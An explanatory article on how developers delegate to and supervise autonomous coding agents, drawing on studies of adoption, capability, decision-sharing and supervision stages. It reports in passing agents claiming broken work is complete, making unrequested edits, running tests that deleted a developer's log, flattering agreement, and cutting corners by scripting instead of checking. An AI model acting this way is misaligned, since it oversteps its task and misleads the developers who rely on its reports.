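# Working with autonomous coding agents: division of work, delegation and debugging systems that change themselves

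## What is an autonomous coding agent, and how does a developer work with one?

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by choosing and taking its own actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. A developer states a goal in ordinary language, for example "find out why the monthly report is wrong and fix it", and the agent works towards it without step-by-step instructions. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are among the best-known examples. These agents came into practical use in the first half of 2025, and part of a programmer's job has since moved from writing code to describing tasks and checking results.

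With two older kinds of AI tool, code completion and chat assistants, the developer does all the work between one model output and the next. Code completion proposes the next line or block as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores it. A chat assistant answers a question, often with code that the developer copies into the project and runs. If the code fails, the developer copies the error message back into the chat and asks again. An agent does much of this work itself. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as generating code, calling other programs and acting on their results. The developer can therefore hand over a whole task, such as a new feature, instead of getting a few lines from completion. A single product can include more than one of these tools, as with GitHub's Copilot, which began as a completion tool and now includes an agent.

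### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file. The program around it, the harness, gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and runs its loop of acting and observing. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, break the loop into four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the history of the work so far. At the start this is just the task description.
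2. The model replies, and the harness searches the reply for a request to use a tool or a statement that the task is complete.
3. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool. For sensitive tools it may ask the user first.
4. If the task is unfinished, the harness adds the reply and the tool's output to the history and goes back to the beginning.

A tool here is any operation that the harness can perform for the model, such as searching the project, changing a file, looking something up on the web or running a command. The model writes its request in a fixed format that the harness can recognise. What an agent can do to a computer therefore depends heavily on the harness. Some harnesses let the model run any terminal command, while others allow only a restricted set.

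The loop is useful because it returns output to the model. When code fails to compile, the error message enters the history, and the model can use it in its next attempt. An agent can repeat this dozens of times, editing until the code compiles and then until the tests pass. It stops when the model's reply marks the task as complete, but this is only the model's judgement and may be wrong.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and most software projects are far larger than that, so the agent searches for the parts it needs. It also needs facts that it can't find by searching the code, such as a team's habits and preferences. Many projects keep guidance files for this purpose. These are plain text notes, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describe how the project is organised, which commands build and test it, and what conventions to follow. The harness loads them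 at the start of each session. Developers write some of them and agents write others.

### One task, from bug report to merge

Suppose a small company tracks its sales in its own program, and a user complains that the monthly report leaves out every order from the last day of the month. A developer pastes the complaint into the agent and adds, "Fix this and write a test for it." The developer can also use the request to guide the agent, by naming the faulty file or the library to use, so that it searches less and makes fewer wrong guesses.

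The agent replies with a plan to find the code behind the report, locate the fault, correct it and run the tests. The developer can change the plan or leave it as it is. The agent then searches the project, opens two files and finds that the report relies on a shared function, `orders_between`, which selects orders from a start date up to but not including an end date. The monthly report passes the last day of the month as the end date, so it omits that day's orders. The agent edits the shared function to include the end date. The developer may watch or do something else while the agent works, and can interrupt with a correction at any time.

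The agent next turns to the project's automated tests, small programs that run pieces of the code and compare the results with the right answers. When the agent tries to execute the command that starts them, the harness pauses and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval before the agent takes a particular action. The developer reads the command and approves it. Many harnesses also offer auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without a person approving each action.

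One of them fails. The yearly report uses the same shared function but supplies 1 January of the following year as its end date, so after the agent's edit it counts New Year's Day orders in two different years. Programmers call this a regression: a failure, introduced by a change, in something that used to work. The failure message goes into the history, and the agent undoes its edit and corrects the monthly report instead. It adds a test for the last day of the month and runs everything again. This time all the tests pass, and the developer sees a diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds to and removes from the existing code. Apart from the new test, it is short:

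```diff
 def monthly_report(orders, year, month):
     start = date(year, month, 1)
-    end = last_day_of_month(start)
+    end = first_day_of_next_month(start)
     return total(orders_between(orders, start, end))
```

The minus sign marks the line being removed, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The developer can accept the diff, send it back with a comment, or reject part of it. Kumar and colleagues describe a case of partial rejection, in which a developer gave Cursor's agent a bug report copied from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The agent searched the code, described the problem and attempted a fix. After a further request, it wrote and ran a test. While reading the diff, the developer noticed that the agent had wrongly changed a function call, rejected that change, and moved on to the remaining five. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, so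 its mistake is poor evidence of how often current models err, but developers still work with agents in this way.

Most teams add one more check before a finished change joins the shared code. The developer or the agent saves the change as a commit, an entry in the project's history, and opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the shared codebase. Colleagues read the diff and comment, and the tests often run again on a separate machine. Reviewers can also hand work back to the agent. Robbes and colleagues point to pull requests on GitHub in which a developer used the comments to give the agent further jobs, such as improving the documentation. When an authorized person merges the pull request, the new line becomes part of the program. Correcting a mistake after that requires another change, and other people may be relying on the faulty code in the meantime.

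Supervision is everything the developer does during this process to direct, watch, correct and check the agent's work. Developers vary a good deal in how many of their opportunities to supervise they use.

### How common agents are and how much they can do

Agents leave traces in the projects they work on, so researchers can estimate how many projects use them. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for guidance files, agents' configuration files, and commits that name an agent as author or co-author. As of 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained guidance or configuration files. Including commits raised the estimate of projects using agents to 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%. Younger projects were more likely to show traces, but large and mature projects had adopted agents at about the same rate as small ones. Commits made with an agent's help were larger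 than those made by people alone, and many of them added features or fixed bugs.

These percentages measure only whether a project uses agents at all, so a project where agents write nearly everything counts the same as one that uses them occasionally. They may also be too low, because developers can turn off the marks in an agent's settings. Use had also been climbing quickly since March 2025, so a count made in February is already out of date.

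*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the 2025 survey, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. The increase may partly reflect a difference in who answered, though only a very lopsided sample would explain all of it.

The usual measure of ability is the length of the tasks agents can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements. In its original series, the length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours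 were unreliable with the tasks then in use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

These lengths measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not how long an agent can run unattended. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

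A model's chance of success also varies between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer can't tell from the horizon which of these groups a particular job falls into.

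The exact horizon lengths are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. For GPT-5, that means a horizon between about one hour and a little over five.

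A larger reservation is that METR's standard tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR compares its human testers to new hires who do not yet know the project. According to Newsroom America, the November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

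OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. One likely reason the rates are not higher is that real tasks depend on unwritten knowledge and standards. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. AI research is a narrow part of software work, so these rates may not apply to software work at a bank or a web shop.

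### Code, actions and the agent itself

If an agent reports some failed tasks as complete, its user has to check its work, and the code is the obvious place to start. The diff shows every changed line, the tests run some of those lines, and reviewers have long experience with both.

A developer needs to check the agent's actions separately from the code it produces. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. In the monthly report example, the test command might have connected to the company's live database and filled it with invented orders, and the diff would look the same. To catch this, the developer would have to read the command at the permission prompt or the session record afterwards.

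A self-modifying agent makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, tools or harness code, so that later runs behave differently. The developer therefore has to check the agent as well as the code it writes. Suppose that after fixing the report, the agent adds a line to the project's guidance file: "End dates are never included." That is true of `orders_between`, but it may be false of the function that calculates holiday pay. The harness loads the note at the start of every later session, so it could cause a fault weeks later in code unrelated to sales. A line in a guidance file is the mildest case, because the file is usually stored with the project's code and a reviewer can see the new line in the diff. Changes to a memory or harness stored outside the project would not appear there.

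## Who decides what when a developer and an agent share a task?

A request such as "fix the monthly report" leaves someone to decide where to make the correction, what code to write and when the job is finished. The largest study of how people and agents divide these decisions is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

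### Counting decisions

Anthropic's researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, go through each transcript and list the meaningful decisions in it, rather than reading the sessions themselves. They defined planning as choosing what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They defined execution as choosing which files to change, what code to write and in which language, and which commands to run. The model credited each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of the planning and the user's share of the execution for every session.

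The monthly report fix shows what such a count includes. Sorted by hand under the same definitions, its main decisions look like this:

| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing orders to the report | Planning | Developer |
| Add a test for the fault | Planning | Developer |
| Make the correction in the shared function | Planning | Agent |
| Undo that and correct the monthly report instead | Planning | Agent |
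| Which files to search and open | Execution | Agent |
| Pass the first day of the next month as the end date | Execution | Agent |
| Which date the new test should cover | Execution | Agent |
| Which command to run the tests with | Execution | Agent |

The developer made two of the four planning decisions and none of the execution decisions. The developer approved the test command, but the agent chose it. The agent also made the other two planning decisions. One of these, to edit the shared function, broke the yearly report and was the only decision that went wrong.

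A count like this depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. If the agent's two choices of approach count as one decision that it later revised, the developer's share of the planning rises from 50% to 67%. The count also gives a choice of test date the same weight as a choice that could corrupt the accounts. The decision to merge the change comes after the session, so it may not appear in the transcript.

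Anthropic also measured how many actions the agent takes after each prompt. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The average was over 100 in about 2% of sessions.

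### How sound the 70% and 20% figures are

Both figures come from a model's classification of the transcripts, which Anthropic could only partly check. Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted code, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code had recorded code changes. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but it can't confirm who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes, and many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check.

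The sample excludes Claude Code used inside other companies' programming environments. It also excludes non-interactive runs, in which a person or program sends a single prompt and collects the result. Anthropic says these runs are a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions when nobody is there to redirect the agent, so the 70% figure describes work with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic also sells the product it studied and used its own model as the judge, and the conclusion that agents reward expertise instead of replacing it is convenient for the company.

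Evidence from outside Anthropic fits the broad pattern. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 agent users who should do each of 19 activities. Most said that people should define an acceptable result (83%) and make the final decision on whether a change is ready to ship (86%), and that the agent should build throwaway prototypes (84%). Opinion was divided on who should split work into pieces that a person can review, which is also a kind of planning, with 43% favouring the agent and 27% the human. The respondents came from LinkedIn groups and the researchers' own contacts, and their stated preferences may not match how they work.

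*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour directly, measuring who wrote the code that developers finally committed in almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to record in public. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, and in 25% people wrote all of it. These figures don't show who decided what the code should do, since a person who types none of it may still have specified everything. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. People may therefore make a good part of their decisions by correcting something the agent has already done.

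Planning and execution are harder to separate than they appear from the two percentages. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in AI-assisted code editors, found that developers rarely describe the whole task at the start. They frame it in the opening messages, then specify the rest step by step in response to the model's output and to failures. A developer may discover what the report should contain only after seeing a wrong version of it. Anthropic's measure can count that discovery as the user's planning, even though the agent's attempt prompted it.

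### Expertise in the task

In the monthly report example, a developer who knew that the yearly report used the same function could have written, "Leave `orders_between` alone and fix the call in the monthly report." The developer would then have made all of the planning decisions and prevented the regression. Anthropic tried to measure how much this sort of knowledge helps. It used a model to rate each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

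The rating applies to the task at hand, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert.

Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Most of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale from novice to expert went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over all four steps, that compounds to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output.

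Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. This standard was met in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Actual success rates may be higher, because a session can achieve its goal without leaving such evidence. At least partial success was reached in 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of those rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery adds little.

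The differences were also large in sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Experts recovered and reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of them, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts' troubled sessions involved tasks of about twice the estimated value, so the gap in recovery skill may be larger than these rates suggest.

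These comparisons hold the kind of work, task value, month, subject and broad occupation constant, but the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. Some of the measured benefit of expertise may therefore come from overlap between the two ratings. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has fewer reasons to correct the user, which can make the user look more expert. A user who asks for tests gets a higher expertise rating and also produces the evidence required for verified success. A separate study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago gives the finding limited support. He examined tens of thousands of users of Cursor's agent and, according to Cursor, found that experienced developers write more plans before coding and appear more proficient with agents.

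A background in software made much less difference to success than expertise in the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The two groups reached at least partial success almost equally often, at 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they more often tell Claude that the result is what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. Anthropic's model could infer occupations in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary.

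The near-equality does not mean that a lawyer can do a software engineer's job, because lawyers bring their own tasks, such as a script that flags missing clauses in contracts, and these may be easier to program than an engineer's. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code after the session ended. Baumann and colleagues could follow code a little further, because their records link sessions to commits. A model rated 87.5% of their sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, yet only 59.4% of the code that agents produced reached a commit. Developers chose not to commit about 30% of it. A session that looks successful can still leave much of its code unused, though discarding some code is a normal part of trying things out.

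### Less fixing, more running

The kinds of work people brought to Claude Code changed over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20% combined.

The fall in the share of fixing sessions from 33% to 19% does not establish that developers had fewer bugs to fix. Anthropic gave each session a single label for its main purpose, so if an agent writes a feature, breaks something and repairs it in the same session, the repair does not count as fixing. The share would therefore fall if agents caught more of their own mistakes. It would also fall if many new users came to do other things, and the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. The number of fixing sessions may even have grown,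 as it would have if total use rose by over three-quarters.

The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the same period. Anthropic estimated value by matching sessions to job postings on a freelance marketplace, a rough method that is better for comparisons over time than for dollar amounts. The increase was 43% for building tasks and 32% for fixing tasks, so it may simply reflect more ambitious use in general. The increase for fixing tasks would also fit agents making small repairs during other work, leaving the harder ones as separate sessions.

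Delegated tasks have probably kept growing since. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reports a nearly tenfold rise, during the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A longer task contains more decisions for each instruction, so the 70% and 20% figures may already be out of date.

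### Core and peripheral developers

Session records stop before the code joins a shared project. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied that later stage through 9,427 accepted or closed pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Copilot, Codex or Cursor. Their main analysis covers the 6,819 accepted ones. They scored each developer's experience by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed those above the 80th percentile as core developers (390 people) and the rest as peripheral (1,311).

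Core and peripheral developers delegated more similar work to agents than the study's summary implies. Cynthia and colleagues describe core developers as focusing on documentation and tests, which made up 42.7% of their accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral developers used agents about equally for documentation, tests, new features and bug fixes, at about 19–20% each, so documentation and tests made up a little under 40% of their total. Core developers' share of bug fixes was 3.8 percentage points lower. The typical developer in each group had two agent pull requests, but a few heavy users raised the peripheral average to about six, compared with fewer than four for core developers.

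Larger differences appeared in what developers did with the finished work:

| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted requests that people modified first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged with all automated checks passing | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged without any automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

For the two rows on automated checks, Cynthia and colleagues included only cases in which the same person had assigned the task and merged the result. Core developers also commented more in review, though the effect was small. In one case, Copilot fixed a display setting but failed the project's formatting check. The core developer corrected the formatting, tidied the agent's tests and merged the change once everything passed. In another, a peripheral developer repeatedly told Copilot that its tests were failing, and eventually accepted the change with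 two checks still failing. A failed check is sometimes unrelated to the change, so merging despite a failure is not always careless.

The near-equal acceptance rates fit Anthropic's finding that experts do only modestly better than intermediate users. Peripheral developers were hardly novices, since the researchers included only people who had submitted a pull request before 2025. But the two studies measured different things. Experience here means a developer's standing in a particular project, whereas Anthropic rated the knowledge of the task that a user showed in one conversation, and a core developer can be a beginner at a given task.

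A pull request also doesn't record who chose the approach. The developer may have dictated every step or only named a goal, so this study can't confirm or contradict the 70% and 20% split. It does capture the decision to accept the code, which the session data often miss. It covers public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and its data end on 1 August 2025, when these agents were new and much weaker than they are now.

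### How developers' work changes after they start delegating

Delegation may also change which tasks a person takes on. In *More Than Productivity?*, Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) followed 2,305 developers on GitHub for 33 weeks around the launch of Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. Developers who delegated to the agent tried more new things (exploration) without doing less to refine and extend what already existed (exploitation). They also moved into project roles that called for more initiative and oversight.

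Tang and colleagues explain this by arguing that developers who hand routine tasks to an agent have more attention left for new work. Core developers' use of agents for tests and documentation fits this account. Peripheral developers fit it less well, because they delegated new features about as often as tests. The cause may also run the other way, since developers choose when to delegate, and someone already starting a new project has more reason to try an agent.

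In both the panel and Anthropic's data, people are nearer to the decisions about what to build. But the panel tracks a person's mix of work over months, while Anthropic's percentages describe decisions within a session. A developer could spend far more time on new projects and still make 70% of the planning decisions in each one.

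## How do developers delegate a task and supervise it?

People supervised machines that did most of a job on their own long before coding agents existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied how people supervised aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and divided the work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor decides what the machine should do, turns the decision into commands, watches the machine carry them out, and intervenes if something goes wrong. Intervening often means revising the commands, which takes the supervisor back to the teaching stage. After the job, the supervisor considers what happened and uses it to plan the next one.

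An autopilot follows commands that a person has worked out in advance, whereas a coding agent works out most of the steps itself. To see how this changes supervision, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They then asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The diagrams and recordings led them to replace Sheridan's five stages with seven:

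| Sheridan | With a coding agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The written plan doubles as the agent's first instructions |
| Teach | Teach | Only corrections are left, usually after a review |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers often look away during the run and check the finished work |
| Intervene | Teach or Manual Fix | The developer instructs the agent again or edits the code by hand |
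| Learn | Update Assets | Lessons go into files that guide later runs |

### One task through the seven stages

Suppose the accountant at the company with the faulty monthly report now wants to open that report in a spreadsheet. The developer writes, "Let people export the monthly report," and asks the agent for a plan (Plan). The agent proposes an export button that produces a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. The developer agrees. For a larger task, the plan might go through several drafts before the work starts.

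The developer works on something else while the agent runs (Wait), then checks on it after a few minutes (Monitor) and sees it installing a package for formatting spreadsheets. The developer sends a message, "Use the built-in csv module," and the agent switches to it without stopping. If the agent had been building the wrong thing, the developer would have stopped it and gone back to Plan.

The agent finishes and all the tests pass. The developer opens an exported file (Review) and finds the total too high, because the export counts refunds as sales. The developer also sees in the diff that the agent changed a shared date format, which would alter the dates on customers' invoices. The developer asks it to list refunds as negative amounts and restore the old format (Teach). The agent runs again, and the developer reviews the result and finds that one column heading is still wrong. Describing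 the problem would take longer than correcting it, so the developer edits the heading (Manual Fix) and checks the result one last time. The developer then adds a line about refunds to the project's guidance file (Update Assets), so the next plan doesn't have to repeat it.

Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the drawings more like his. The stages that differ from his, such as Wait and Review, are therefore better supported than the ones that match. The framework also describes developers' habits without showing which ones produce better software.

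The researchers then applied it to 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In a sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 on Review, 230 on Update Assets, 204 on Plan, 73 on Monitor and 40 on Manual Fix. These counts reflect what people choose to write about, not how they spend their time. But several developers said they put effort into the plan so that they could stop watching, and one reported that a tight enough plan let the whole job run in a single pass.

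### The whole task or one piece at a time

In early 2025, developers had more success giving an agent a task in steps than handing it over all at once. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they had contributed to. Some pasted in the whole issue and asked for a solution. Others divided the issue into steps and asked for one at a time, moving on when they were satisfied. Developers succeeded on 83% of the issues they divided and 38% of those they handed over whole. Success meant that the developer was ready to submit the change, or would be after some final configuration or tests.

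Working in pieces took more effort, averaging 11 prompts per issue, compared with 7 for issues handed over whole. Developers working in pieces also read the existing code on more of their issues (83% against 60%). The exact percentages mean little because only 29 issues remained after the researchers excluded four that developers dropped for outside reasons. Developers also chose their own method, and a solution is easier to divide into steps when the developer can already see it. This could exaggerate the advantage of working in pieces. But one participant handed over small, contained issues whole and worked in pieces on harder ones, which would understate that advantage.

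Part of the advantage probably came from the knowledge developers added, since each new piece gave them another chance to add some. They succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent something they knew about the code, but on only 2 of the 7 where they passed on only the issue and material such as error messages. They also succeeded more often when they wrote some of the code by hand (11 of 14 issues, against 5 of 15 when they didn't), but debugging and testing by hand were not associated with success.

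Kumar and colleagues also recorded what got in the way:

- **Unwritten knowledge.** One developer could tell from how long the tests were taking that they were failing, and did not know how to convey this to the agent.
- **Unrequested actions.** The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for any change. In one session it ran tests that nobody had requested, which deleted the log the developer was reading.
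- **Working at the same time.** A developer who edited the code alongside the agent found that it had duplicated part of the fix.
- **Too much text.** One developer missed a link to the documentation in a long reply and went to search the web for it.
- **Agreement and overconfidence.** The agent presented wrong solutions as correct, then reversed them as soon as a developer objected. Developers trusted it less after both.

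A developer who works in pieces runs into the same problems but has less to undo each time.

The 38% is surely out of date, because only three of the 19 had used Cursor before and the model was far weaker than current ones. But developers in a later study still limited how much an agent did between checks. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025, all with at least three years of professional experience. The typical participant gave the agent about two steps per prompt. Two of the 13 had plans of about 70 steps, yet neither ran more than six at once. Another wrote out a feature in detail, listed the steps, and ended with "Please do just step 1 now." Some gave the agent more to do, including two who let 12 or 13 steps run from a single prompt.

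The "vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, in which people accept an agent's code without reading it. Nine of the 13 developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas, which left them among the least able to judge the code, and they did not necessarily read it. They kept control by watching the agent's decisions and trying out the program instead.

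Small batches also helped with a later model. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to compare pairs of long text files. The agent would inspect one or two pairs carefully, then write a rough script instead of looking at the rest. To prevent this, the researcher gave it five pairs per conversation.

By mid-2026, developers seem to have moved some of this division of work from a string of prompts into the plan. Park and colleagues quote one Reddit user who breaks features into smaller pieces for an agent than when coding by hand. The agent can then run for longer, provided each piece has its own test of whether it is finished.

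### What developers keep for themselves

Huang and colleagues collected the tasks that their 99 respondents mentioned and counted how many people thought agents suitable or unsuitable for each:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
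| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans and design | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |

These respondents had all been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people invited replied, so the doubts in the lower rows come from a group that probably liked agents more than most. The monthly report illustrates why old code and business logic rank so low. The company decided at some point whether a refund counts as a negative sale, and the code may not show that decision. The judgements about complexity have become outdated faster, since OpenAI's records for the first half of 2026 show many more people handing over tasks that would take a person a full working day.

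Wu and colleagues collected more recent data in August and September 2026. They recruited users of coding agents through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. The largest cut removed 251 people from the social media group for finishing in under 13 minutes, when pilot testers had typically needed 24. A time cutoff can discard honest answers given quickly and keep careless ones given slowly. The remaining sample was 64% American, and half used agents daily. The sample is not representative of developers in general, and the results rely on people's own accounts of what they do. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

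The most common reason for not delegating was that doing the task alone would be faster or easier (59%), and 38% mentioned the effort of guiding and correcting the agent. Both are also reasons to choose Manual Fix over Teach, but here developers apply them before the work begins. A faster agent would not affect a third reason, which is that 51% sometimes kept a task because they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill.

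When respondents delegated, they rated how independently they let the agent work on each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing and documentation were rated 4 or 5 most often, by 53% and 51% of respondents, compared with only 34% for planning and 39% for security work. This order fits the opinions that Huang and colleagues collected a year earlier. But respondents disagreed about every activity. Even for testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and 13% let it plan independently.

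To compare the two sources of variation, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings of how much freedom an agent gets, while differences between activities, such as writing tests or designing a system, accounted for 2.1%. Knowing who the developer is therefore helps more in predicting a rating than knowing what the activity is.

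The remaining 70.3% belongs to neither, so these figures don't show that supervision is mostly a matter of personality. Some of it may come from developers who trust an agent with their tests but not their documentation, or the reverse. The 27.6% probably reflects more than temperament. A person who works on hospital software and one who makes games at home may rate "testing" differently because of the software, and people who favour high numbers on any scale will look like generous delegators. Whatever the cause, if everyone on a team chooses their own settings, similar work can get very different supervision.

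### Why they step in

Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer intervened because the agent was about to modify a file it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. Developers may also miss some of them, since 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

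The agent could have initiated many of these interruptions itself. When asked when it should check in, 57% of developers chose moments when the instructions were ambiguous, and 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. People tended to want check-ins where they had seen things go wrong. Of those who had stepped in over excess changes, 59% wanted the agent to pause when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. In the public session records described earlier, Claude Code rarely asked for clarification, so developers who want an agent to ask questions may need to tell it to.

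The export task went wrong in ways that a better request could have prevented. "Let people export the monthly report" leaves the format, the treatment of refunds and the limits of the work for the agent to guess. A bounded version might read:

```text
Add a CSV export to the monthly report page.

Scope: one "Export" button, and one new function in reports.py.
Use Python's built-in csv module. List refunds as negative amounts.

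The task is done when a new test passes and all existing tests still pass. In the new test, orders of 40, 25 and 10 euros and a refund of 25 euros must give four rows that add up to 50 euros.

Do not change: orders_between, the shared date format, or anything
in the invoices folder. Do not install packages.

Stop and ask if: you need to edit any file other than reports.py,
the report page and the tests, or you find a kind of order that
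these instructions do not mention.
```

Each part answers a failure that the studies record:

| Part of the request | Failure it guards against | How often, or where, it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Extra changes and overcomplicated methods | 51% and 54% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in for these reasons |
| Done when | Reporting unfinished or broken work as complete | 41% of the same respondents often saw this |
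| Do not change | Edits to files the agent should leave alone | 35% had stepped in; an agent also modified a file that one of Huang and colleagues' participants was editing |
| Stop and ask | Guessing at the meaning of an instruction | 65% had stepped in over a misunderstanding or wrong direction |

Developers on Reddit described techniques very similar to those in this request. One writes a "change contract" that lists the allowed files, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. Another sets a one-line definition of done and treats anything beyond it as a distraction. These are reports of what people find useful, and Park and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether more planning reduces later correction.

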